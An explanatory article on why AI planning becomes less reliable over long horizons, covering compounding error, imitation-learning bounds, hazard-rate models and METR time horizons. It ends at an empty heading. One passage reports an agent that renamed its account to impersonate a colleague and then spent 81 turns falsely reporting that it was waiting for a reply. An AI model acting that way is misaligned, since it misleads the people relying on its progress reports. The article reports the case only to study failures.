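# Reliability of Long-Horizon AI Planning in Safety-Relevant Applications

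## What does it mean for a plan to be reliable over a long horizon?

In AI, planning means choosing a sequence of actions intended to reach a goal. AI systems plan routes for vehicles and robots, series of laboratory experiments, and schedules of trades for investment portfolios. Early actions change what later ones can achieve, so one mistake near the start can spoil much of what follows, and the chance that the whole plan works usually falls as the plan gets longer. The reliability of long-horizon planning concerns how far ahead a system can plan and act before that chance becomes too low for the job. Where a failure can injure someone, destroy a sample or lose a client's savings, this limit directly affects how much a system may do before a person checks its work.

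Several kinds of AI planner do this work. Classical search and optimisation programs use a model, written by engineers, that lists the available actions, their effects and a penalty for each. They look for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, or the one that does so with the lowest total penalty. A learned world model is a neural network trained on data to predict what an action will lead to, and a planner can use those predictions to test candidate actions. A language-model agent runs a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in a loop. The model picks an action, software carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back to the model.

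*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, distinguishes the agent, which picks the actions, from the harness, the software that runs the tools, stores memory and handles retries. It reports that the harness is often what limits the length of task a system can finish. A figure for how far ahead a model can plan therefore measures the model and its harness together.

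### A forty-step patrol

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes the ANYmal, a four-legged robot that walks to set locations, collects visual, thermal or gas readings, and looks for leaks, corrosion and faulty equipment. A hypothetical robot of this kind inspects a chemical plant at night. It visits ten stations and takes four actions, or steps, at each: it walks there, lines up its sensors, takes a reading, and works out from the reading whether the rest of the route is still safe. The *plan* is the list of forty actions in order, with any conditions attached to them.

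A *dependent step* is an action whose success depends on the results of earlier actions, and most of the forty are dependent steps. The walk to station six starts wherever the walk to station five ended. Whether the robot may enter the compressor room depends on a gas reading at station three. If the robot misjudges its position by half a metre at station two and never corrects the mistake, the error carries over into every later walk.

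Ten robots that each read one gauge would collect the same number of readings, but an error by one would not affect the others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research nonprofit METR tracks AI models' abilities, makes the same distinction. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is a single long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

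The *planning horizon* is how far ahead a plan reaches, measured in dependent steps or in time. It can be much shorter than the task. A robot that plans one station at a time, four steps ahead, can still finish a patrol of forty steps. Chen and colleagues instead use "horizon" to mean the number of sequential decisions a task requires, which is the same for every system that attempts it.

### Which task is the long one?

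Suppose the patrol takes the robot fifty minutes and would take a technician thirty. On another night the robot stands beside a suspect valve for eight hours and reports any leak, a job with perhaps three steps. A manager also asks the robot's language model to work out from the maintenance records why a pump vibrates. The model finishes in ten minutes, after fifteen look-ups, and an engineer would have needed half a day. The patrol is the longest of these jobs by number of steps, the valve watch by elapsed time, and the pump diagnosis by human working time.

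Many published measurements of AI agents use human working time. The *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. METR stresses that this measures a task's difficulty, not how long an AI system can run unattended. Task length also does not capture all of the difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours. Its breakdown by kind of work ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

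Counting the steps a system actually took can mislead too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the agent changed only two things outside itself, the account name and the misdirected message, and those changes caused the damage. Wang and colleagues also point out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a long log may reflect failures on a short task. A horizon therefore conveys very little unless its unit is stated.

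### Planning, execution and feedback

Planning chooses the steps and execution carries them out, and either can fail without the other. A robot can slip on a wet grating while following a good route, or keep its footing on a route that runs through a locked corridor. These failures need different remedies, since a better planner would not improve the robot's grip.

A system carries out an *open-loop plan* as written, without using new observations. The robot would walk the whole patrol using distances it calculated at the dock. This is sensible if the starting point is known, each action has exactly one predictable result and nothing else in the building moves. The simplest form of classical planning makes these assumptions. A system revises a *closed-loop plan* based on what it observes along the way. If a trolley blocks the corridor, the robot goes round it.

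Feedback helps only if the system notices the error and responds to it. The agent that was waiting for Alex Turner received new observations throughout. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation. The sample includes only failed runs, so the figures do not measure how often feedback prevents failure.

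*Receding-horizon planning* means planning many steps ahead, carrying out only the first few, and then planning again. Its best-known form is model predictive control, which chemical plants and oil refineries have used since the 1980s. The controller measures the current state of the process. It then uses a model to predict what different series of adjustments would do over the next *N* steps, and picks the series with the lowest cost. A typical cost, added up over those steps, is

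*J* = Σ *w*(*r* − *x*)² + Σ *v*(Δ*u*)²

Here *r* is the target (such as a temperature), *x* is the predicted value, Δ*u* is the change in the control setting, and *w* and *v* are weights that balance accuracy against smooth adjustments. The search excludes any series of adjustments that would break a limit, such as a maximum pressure. The controller makes only the first adjustment in the best series, then measures again and solves the same problem with the horizon moved one step forward.

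For the robot, *N* might be twenty steps of half a second each. It plans ten seconds of walking, walks for half a second, and then plans again. Prediction errors are largest at the far end of the plan, but the robot replaces that part with a newer prediction before acting on it. However, the calculation includes nothing beyond ten seconds unless engineers add it, so the robot may walk into a dead end or use up the charge it needs to get home.

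A common approach is to put a long-range planner above a short-range one. In *Harness Robotic OS*, Yan, Heng and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot that patrols a residential estate this way. A classical planner computes a route through all the inspection points on a stored three-dimensional map. The robot treats that route as a reference while a second planner keeps recomputing the next stretch of path around anything the sensors detect. A language-model layer interprets images and can pause or reorder tasks that do not affect safety, but it is not part of the fast loop that controls the robot's motion.

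### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Yan and colleagues report that their robot reached all of its waypoints and that it detected representative hazards 85 to 95% of the time. The robot could complete its route every time and still miss a blocked fire passage, so a claim of success has to define success.

A claim of reliability also has to include how often the system succeeds. One good patrol demonstrates *capability*, meaning that the system can do the task. *Reliability* means doing it correctly every time under stated conditions, and engineers express it as a probability. For a long plan, the useful quantity is *per-step reliability*, the probability that the system does a step correctly given that it did the earlier ones correctly. The patrol's chance of success is the product of these probabilities for its forty steps, and can be far lower than any of them. The *hazard rate*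 is the corresponding chance of failing at the next step or moment, given no failure so far.

A more capable system is not necessarily more reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They also note that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. A controller that only keeps a tank at one temperature would be an example.

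An average success rate doesn't show whether failures are predictable. Suppose two robots each complete nine patrols in ten. One fails whenever the floor is wet, so the plant can keep it in its dock on those nights, but the other fails without any pattern that the staff can find, so they can never leave it alone. METR found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone about to hand over a two-hour job needs to know which group it belongs to, and the 50% figure doesn't show this.

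Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. A system that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. A system that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score means little without the success rate.

### Failing harmlessly and failing badly

At step 29 the robot walks past an open service shaft. If it loses track of its position there and stands still, station eight goes unread and the task fails, but nobody is worse off. If it keeps walking, it may fall on someone working below. Each counts as one failed patrol in a success rate, but falling on someone is a *harmful failure*, one that injures people, destroys something of value or loses money that the owner could not afford to lose.

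Wang and colleagues treat safety separately from task completion for this reason, and note that stopping can preserve safety while preventing the agent from completing the task. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. An average would overrate an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Aviation sets targets for the rate of catastrophes, and Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's figure of one per billion flight hours.

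Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, and Wang and colleagues apply these terms to AI agents. A fault is the cause, such as a loose sensor mount. An error is the resulting deviation in the system's state, such as a position estimate that is half a metre out. A failure occurs when the system breaks its specification, which might happen twenty steps later at the edge of a shaft. Something could still catch the error before then.

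The value of that chance depends on what the system has done in the meantime. An *irreversible action* is one the system cannot undo with the means it has. On its way to station seven, the robot pushes through a fire door that opens from only one side. This is irreversible for the robot because it cannot get back in unless someone, such as a guard, opens the door. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for a software agent to restore an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state exists, the agent can restore it without a person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last condition if anyone has read it.

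Other definitions are looser. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible when no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, so a refund would count as a remedy for a mistaken payment. Waghmare and Sufi object that an action can do serious harm before compensation arrives. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Classifying real actions takes judgement under any of these definitions. When Sufi, with AI assistance, rated 148 software tools from the pair's draft list, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a class harder to undo.

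A *safe fallback state* is a condition that the system can enter and hold without harm when its plan fails, such as a vehicle standing still. Whether one is available depends on where the system is. The robot can sit down on a level floor but not halfway up a staircase, and if it sits down in an escape route, it blocks people trying to leave. Once it has passed the one-way door, it can no longer count on returning to its dock. *Runtime assurance* is one way to reach the fallback in time. A simple, thoroughly checked monitor overrides the unverified planner when the system is near a safety limit, for instance when the cameras show an edge within half a metre.

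An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. For the robot, the conditions might include a mapped building, dry floors and patrols of no more than forty steps.

### Three applications

The robot's operators would learn of a fall almost at once, but many errors take longer to show. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault typically occurred about 18% of the way through, and the median gap before a visible symptom was 67% of the run. Navigation, experiment design and investing differ widely in how long errors take to show and in how serious the consequences of a late discovery are. The horizons in the table are rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

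| Application | Typical horizon | How soon an error shows | Can the system undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and robot navigation | Seconds for the next stretch of path, minutes to hours for the route | Within seconds for a collision; later for a wrong turn or a draining battery | It can usually retrace a wrong turn, but not a collision or a fall |
| Laboratory experiments | A few to hundreds of experiments, over days to months | When the measurement comes back, hours to weeks later; a mislabelled sample may mislead for longer | It can repeat an experiment while material lasts; used samples and lost time are gone |
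| Portfolio optimisation | Several trading periods, from days to years | Often months or years, because chance movements in prices hide a poor decision | It can sell a holding at the current price; past losses and trading costs remain |

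## Why does accuracy fall as a plan gets longer?

Long plans are less reliable than short ones partly because they have more steps that can fail. One mistake can also make the next more likely, and a small error in a planner's predictions can grow with each further step it predicts. A system can even perform every step correctly and still end up in a state from which it can't reach its goal. The main cause affects how quickly accuracy falls and what engineers can do about it.

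### Small error rates multiply

Suppose the inspection robot has the same per-step reliability *p* at every step, and one failed step ruins the patrol. The chance that it completes *H* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *H* times:

chance of success = *p*^*H*

With a per-step reliability of 99%, the robot completes its forty-step patrol 67% of the time, and a patrol of 100 steps only 37% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives the longest plan that succeeds at a chosen rate *s*:

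*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The answer depends heavily on *s*. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the robot can complete 68 steps at least half the time, but only one step 99% of the time. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, it needs an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step.

| Per-step reliability | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Longest plan at 50% success | Longest plan at 99% success |
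|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero | 6 steps | None |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 68 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 692 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to make the optimistic point that once the error rate is low, halving it roughly doubles the length of plan a system can complete. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a test of single questions, but it increases the number of steps the robot can complete at a 50% success rate from 68 to 138.

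The formula assumes that reliability stays the same from step to step and that the system never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues note that the computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive language model produces text one piece at a time, each based on the text so far.) Both assumptions can be wrong, so actual accuracy can be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

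It is also easy to mistake the overall share of correct steps for *p*. If the robot starts one night in a hundred with a broken sensor and gets every step wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other nights, 99% of its steps are correct overall. The formula then predicts that 37% of 100-step patrols succeed, but 99% do, because the errors all fall on the same few nights. Per-step reliability counts only steps for which every earlier step was correct, so here it is 99% at step one and 100% from then on.

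### One error makes the next more likely

In imitation learning, engineers record what an expert does in many situations and train a program to make the same choices. The recordings cover only the situations the expert got into, so a program that copies a good driver may have seen very few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. Once it makes a mistake and starts to drift, it is poorly prepared for what comes next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task.

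*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a program can do than the expert it imitates. Let *ε* be the chance that the program departs from the expert's choice in the situations the expert meets, and let the loss on each step be at most 1. Over *H* steps, the program's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most *H*²*ε*. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the bound would be *Hε*.

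*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses a short calculation to explain why the expected number of bad steps can grow with the square of a plan's length. If a program has error rate *ε* per step, the chance that its first error comes at step *t* is *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t* − 1). If it never recovers, a plan of *H* steps then has *H* − *t* + 1 bad steps. Multiplying these and summing over *t* gives the expected number of bad steps. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the program averages 0.8 bad steps in a run of 40 and 3.2 in a run of 80, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number. A program that recovered after each bad step would average 0.04 and 0.08.

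The amount that goes wrong grows with the square of the plan's length, while the chance of any error grows more slowly. In the same example, the program completes 96% of its 40-step runs and 92% of its 80-step runs without error. An operator who looked only at those percentages would see that bad runs become more common but miss that they also get worse.

Some problems reach the *H*²*ε* limit, so no lower limit holds for all cases. But the limit assumes the worst about recovery. Ross and colleagues show that if a single wrong action adds at most *u* to the later loss when the expert takes over afterwards, a program with error rate *ε* in the situations it gets itself into loses at most *uHε*. When the expert could recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. Their training method, DAgger, runs the program, has the expert say what it should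 have done in the situations it reached, and adds those answers to the training data.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weaken the pessimistic result further. They proved that when a program learns from recordings alone, its loss for a given number of recordings need only grow in proportion to the horizon, and need not grow at all if the total reward for a run has a fixed ceiling. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not increase in longer runs. The proof requires that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that one shared rule covers all the steps, and that the program can represent the expert's rule. The loss again grows with the square of the horizon when the program has to learn a separate rule for each step, and it can also do so when the expert's choices are partly random.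 Squared growth is therefore a risk for some learned controllers, but not necessarily for all of them.

Language models have a related problem, because the text they work from includes their own earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a dictionary pairing five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the plan (which word comes next) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so that the model could fail only in execution.

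The researchers tested seven models on this task, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and told them to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, within 15 turns, the best model's chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50%. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. Earlier mistakes could not explain this, because the researchers marked a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its last stated total, even if that total was wrong.

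Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because earlier mistakes in the conversation make the model more likely to produce new ones. To separate these two remaining explanations, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns, inserted wrong totals at a rate they chose, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length accounted for some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy.

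"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, largely avoided this problem. With thinking turned on, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at turn 100 did not fall even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, these models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for getting the task right, whereas ordinary language-model training rewards them for continuing the text in a likely way. Second, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn is less influenced by previous ones. The experiment doesn't show which reason matters more.

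Adding numbers is much simpler than running a laboratory, but the researchers also looked for the same pattern in published records of failed agent runs. They estimate that roughly 48% of failures in a simulated household, 33% in an online shopping test and 20% in a test of general assistance resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They classified the failures by hand and acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively whether a step in such tasks is correct.

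### Prediction errors grow inside the planner

A planner that uses a world model predicts the result of one action, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next. Any error in the first prediction becomes part of the input to the second. Let *e* be the largest error the model makes in predicting one step from a correct starting point, and let *L* be the most by which one step can multiply an error that is already there. After two steps the error is at most *e* + *Le*, after three it is at most *e* + *Le* + *L*²*e*, and after *H* steps it is at most

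*e*(*L*^*H* − 1) / (*L* − 1)

When *L* is exactly 1, errors add up without being amplified, and the limit is *He*. The robot that misjudged its position by half a metre at station two was close to this case, since the error stayed at half a metre as the robot moved on.

Small differences in *L* have large effects. If each step magnifies errors by 10%, so that *L* = 1.1, the error can be about 16 times the one-step error after 10 steps and about 1,164 times after 50. A model that is accurate to one centimetre over one step could therefore be almost 12 metres out after 50 steps. The error never exceeds 10 times the one-step error, however long the plan is, if each step instead shrinks errors by 10% (*L* = 0.9).

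Whether *L* is above or below 1 depends largely on the thing being predicted. A tank that loses heat to its surroundings drifts towards the same temperature wherever it starts, so an error in its estimated current temperature matters less the further ahead the model predicts. But when a legged robot has begun to tip over, a slight error in its estimated angle soon becomes a large one. Improving the model's one-step accuracy lowers the starting point *e* but does not stop this growth. If *L* is 1.1, making *e* ten times smaller lets a long plan run only about 24 more steps before the error reaches the same size.

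The formula gives an upper limit, and real errors often partly cancel. However, planning can undo some of this benefit. A planner compares many candidate plans and picks the one with the best predicted result, which favours plans whose results the model has overestimated. The model's average prediction error can therefore be smaller than its error on the chosen plan.

Fresh observations limit error by shortening the chain of predictions. If the robot measures its position every five steps, each chain starts from a measured state, and with *L* = 1.1 the error can grow to only about 6 times *e* before the next measurement, apart from any error in the measurement itself. This is a large part of why receding-horizon planning works. Fresh observations help less with decisions that the system must make now based on what will happen fifty steps later.

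### Correct steps towards a dead end

A system can also carry out every step correctly and still fail because it chose the wrong steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that this is a basic weakness of language-model agents. They say an agent that reasons step by step follows a *step-wise greedy policy*, meaning that at each step it scores the available actions by how good they look now and takes the best one. Under this policy, the inspection robot would always walk to the nearest unvisited station, even if that left the farthest one until the battery was nearly flat.

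They prove three propositions about such agents, each by constructing a small artificial world:

- Suppose the agent's score favours action A over action B at some point. Then there is a world in which A leads to nothing and B leads to a reward of any size one likes. The greedy agent gets nothing, so its shortfall has no upper limit.
- Keeping several options open does not remove the problem. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial plans, say five, and drops the rest. A world that offers six attractive decoys and one good but unattractive action makes it drop the good action at the first step.
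- An agent that simulates what happens one step after each action will see the reward and choose correctly in worlds where every purely greedy agent fails.

Looking ahead delays the problem but does not remove it. In an appendix, the researchers consider a planner that adds up the rewards over the next *k* actions in a task of *H* steps. If each reward lies one action beyond the planner's view, it can miss (*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1) of them, rounded down. In a forty-step task, a planner that looks three actions ahead can miss nine rewards.

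These worst-case results show that greedy choice can fail badly, but not how often it does. They also allow for agents whose scores contain no information about the future. If the scores accurately predicted the final outcome of each action, always taking the highest-scoring action would be the best possible policy. The disagreement is about how close a trained language model's scores come to that accuracy.

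Wang, Wu and colleagues studied why accuracy falls as plans get longer, using questions that require following links through a network of facts. To find the country where a film's director was born, for example, an agent goes from the film to the director, then to the town of birth, then to the country. Every question came with a piece of the network that contained a valid route, so missing information could not cause a failure. The researchers used LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and is small by current standards, and changed only how it chose its next link. They also built traps, which were links that scored well immediately but led to poor results.

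| How the agent chose | Fell for a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Accuracy fell for every method as the number of links grew, but it fell more slowly with lookahead. The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced the agent to make a correct first choice, and they all failed when the researchers forced it into a trap. The first step therefore accounted for most of the difference between the methods, at least on this task.

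The proposed remedy, FLARE, simulates several possible futures before each action, by default three steps long, and uses a language model to score their outcomes against one another. It averages the scores for each possible first action, takes the action with the best average, and repeats the process from the new position. On the hardest of three question sets, FLARE raised average accuracy across four models and two agent designs from 59.8% to 71.8%. With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model that chose step by step, in five of six comparisons and came within 0.1 points of it in the sixth.

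These results are stronger evidence for lookahead than for the claim that reasoning cannot produce a plan. In a simulated household, FLARE completed 77.8% of tasks, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% without explicit search while it worked. Training had apparently given that agent considerable foresight, as one would expect if a model's scores can come to reflect later consequences.

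Newer models still have difficulty with distant consequences. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on forks in long tasks, where the evidence for the right choice appears only in later work. On average, accuracy fell as that evidence lay further ahead. More reasoning made little difference. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and by +2.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models reasoned longest on the forks they got wrong most often. Reasoning helped in the adding-up task because the model already had everything it needed, whereas at a fork it has to predict work that hasn't been done yet.

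FLARE avoids this by simulating the future, which it can do because following a link in a network of facts always has the same result. A robot or a trading system would have to rely on a world model, whose errors may grow with each simulated step. Looking further ahead would then make its choices less short-sighted but add prediction error, so planning beyond some distance can make them worse.

### Does the risk rise or fall along the way?

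Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results, which is that agents have a constant hazard rate. This means that an agent that has not yet failed is as likely to fail in the last minute of a task as in the first. Ord measured a task's length by how long it would take a person, so the hazard rate is the chance of failure per minute of human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life. Its chance of success is 25% on a task twice that long, and in general doubling the length squares the success rate.

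The model implies much shorter time horizons when the required success rate is higher. An agent's 80% horizon should be about 1/3 of its 50% horizon, its 99% horizon about 1/70, and its 99.9% horizon about 1/700. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2025 model, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered that ratio, about a quarter, close enough to a third given how noisy the data were.

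Human success rates did not fit the pattern so well. On the same set of tasks, people succeeded about 50% of the time when a task took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would lower that to about 6% for twelve-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the figures combined people of different ability, which could produce the same slower decline.

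Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate change with length. With *T* for the 50% time horizon and *t* for the length of the task, the curve is

chance of success = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant when *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. He gives a typical *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. As models have improved, *T* has lengthened, but Ord notes that *k*, which sets the shape of the curve, has changed little.

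The table applies the formula to these values.

| Task length as a multiple of the 50% time horizon | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard implies a higher success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. The lower rate matters most where failure is dangerous, because those jobs need far more than 50% reliability. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, so a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes. With *k* at 0.6, it would be seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolated from the 50% horizon. The curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull, and in one of Ord's examples it gives a 99%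 horizon twenty times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain. An operator who needs one will have to test the system at that level, because it can't be reliably inferred from a published 50% horizon.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, appears to find the opposite. He analysed 10,664 runs of nine language models on four kinds of artificial task in which he set the number of dependent steps. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, he compared how well three curves described success as the number of steps grew. The *p*^*H* curve fit best in 28 of them. He also reports that average per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises as a run goes on.

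The two findings rest on different measurements. METR's tasks vary in kind and difficulty, and the analysis uses only each task's length and whether the agent completed it, so it doesn't show when in a run an agent failed. Mittal counts individual steps, which are nearly identical. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) draws the same contrast between its own measure, the hazard per step on trivial steps, and METR's, which covers whole tasks and measures their length by how long they take humans.

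Mixing easy and hard tasks can also make the hazard rate seem to fall when it is constant in every task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% chance in each minute of a hard one, and attempts equal numbers of both. In the first minute, 5.5% of all runs fail. After half an hour, most of the hard runs have failed and the remaining runs are nearly all easy, so only about 1.5% fail in the next minute. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, and the Weibull analysis does not rule it out. A *k* of 0.6 therefore does not show that a robot that has completed an hour of its patrol is safer in the second hour.

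Mittal's evidence for a rising hazard also has problems. His accuracy figures appear to include steps taken after a run had already gone wrong, and he says that agents rarely recovered. In that case, accuracy would fall along a run even if the hazard were constant. For example, if 5% of the surviving runs fail at each of 30 steps and never recover, an average of 76% of runs are still correct during the first ten steps and 27% during the last ten. His comparison also left out the Weibull curve, so it shows only that *p*^*H* fit better than a straight line and a sudden threshold.

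Some of his other numbers are hard to reconcile. He gives an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100. But a reliability of 0.61 per step would give a success rate of about 0.02 at 8 steps and practically zero at 100. He doesn't explain the gap. He may have calculated a separate curve for each model and task and then averaged the results. The easiest combinations would then keep the average up at long horizons, as in the example of easy and hard tasks.

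Better evidence of a rising hazard comes from his tool-use task, in which an agent follows a hidden chain and learns each link only by inspecting the one before. Qwen2.5-72B, an older Alibaba model, succeeded every time at 2 and 4 steps, 87% of the time at 8 steps and 13% at 16. If its hazard had stayed at its average over the first 8 steps, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time at 16, so the results at 8 steps gave almost no warning of the drop. The scores are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 15 attempts, but a drop from 87% to 13% is unlikely to be due to chance.

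Mittal tested models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do much better on his tasks, but accuracy still falls as plans get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D worlds in which a chain of mechanical events has to work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as much on 13-step chains as on short ones. The decline was much smaller when the model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness.

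### When a system catches its own errors

Errors need not compound, however. The *p*^*H* formula assumes that every error is fatal, which is false of most real work. People make mistakes and still finish long projects because they notice most of the mistakes and fix them.

Correcting errors before they do any harm has the same effect as making fewer of them. If a system makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten in time, only 0.1% of steps cause a failure, and a 100-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 37%. To succeed 99% of the time, the system would have to repair 99 of every 100 errors. The success rate still falls as the plan gets longer, but it may fall slowly enough not to matter for the job.

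How much this helps depends on how well systems notice their errors, and the experiments are not very encouraging. In the link-following task, the greedy agent recovered from 5.4% of its first errors, and even FLARE recovered from fewer than a third. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total on every turn. Google's Gemma3 models improved at first, but their accuracy dropped sharply once the checking had used up their limited memory for text. Thinking versions of Qwen3 barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

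Models may also check their work less often when the input is long, even though a long task gives them more to check. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that additional context led models to start fewer self-checks and reason more briefly. Adding an instruction to check everything again raised accuracy, so the models could find some of the errors they had been missing. The instruction helped less when the extra context remained.

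The evidence is mixed on whether removing old material from the model's history helps. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing the model only its most recent turns, which worked because the last total contained everything the model needed. When Mittal shortened the history in his tasks, accuracy fell faster with length. He suggests that the agents lost earlier reasoning they still needed. A harness that deletes the record of a mistake may also delete the information needed to correct it.

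Even a system that notices every error can correct only those it can undo. The robot cannot undo going through the one-way fire door or falling into the service shaft. If it could reliably repair all its other mistakes, far fewer than forty steps could make the patrol fail. If three steps allowed an irreversible mistake and the robot got each one right 99% of the time, it would get through all three about 97% of the time.

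## How far ahead can current AI systems plan reliably?

The strongest language-model agents tested in the first half of 2026 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours or more. They succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks several times shorter. METR, which made these measurements, does not publish a figure for 99% success.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the gains are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on work that needs judgement than on coding.

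### How METR estimates a time horizon

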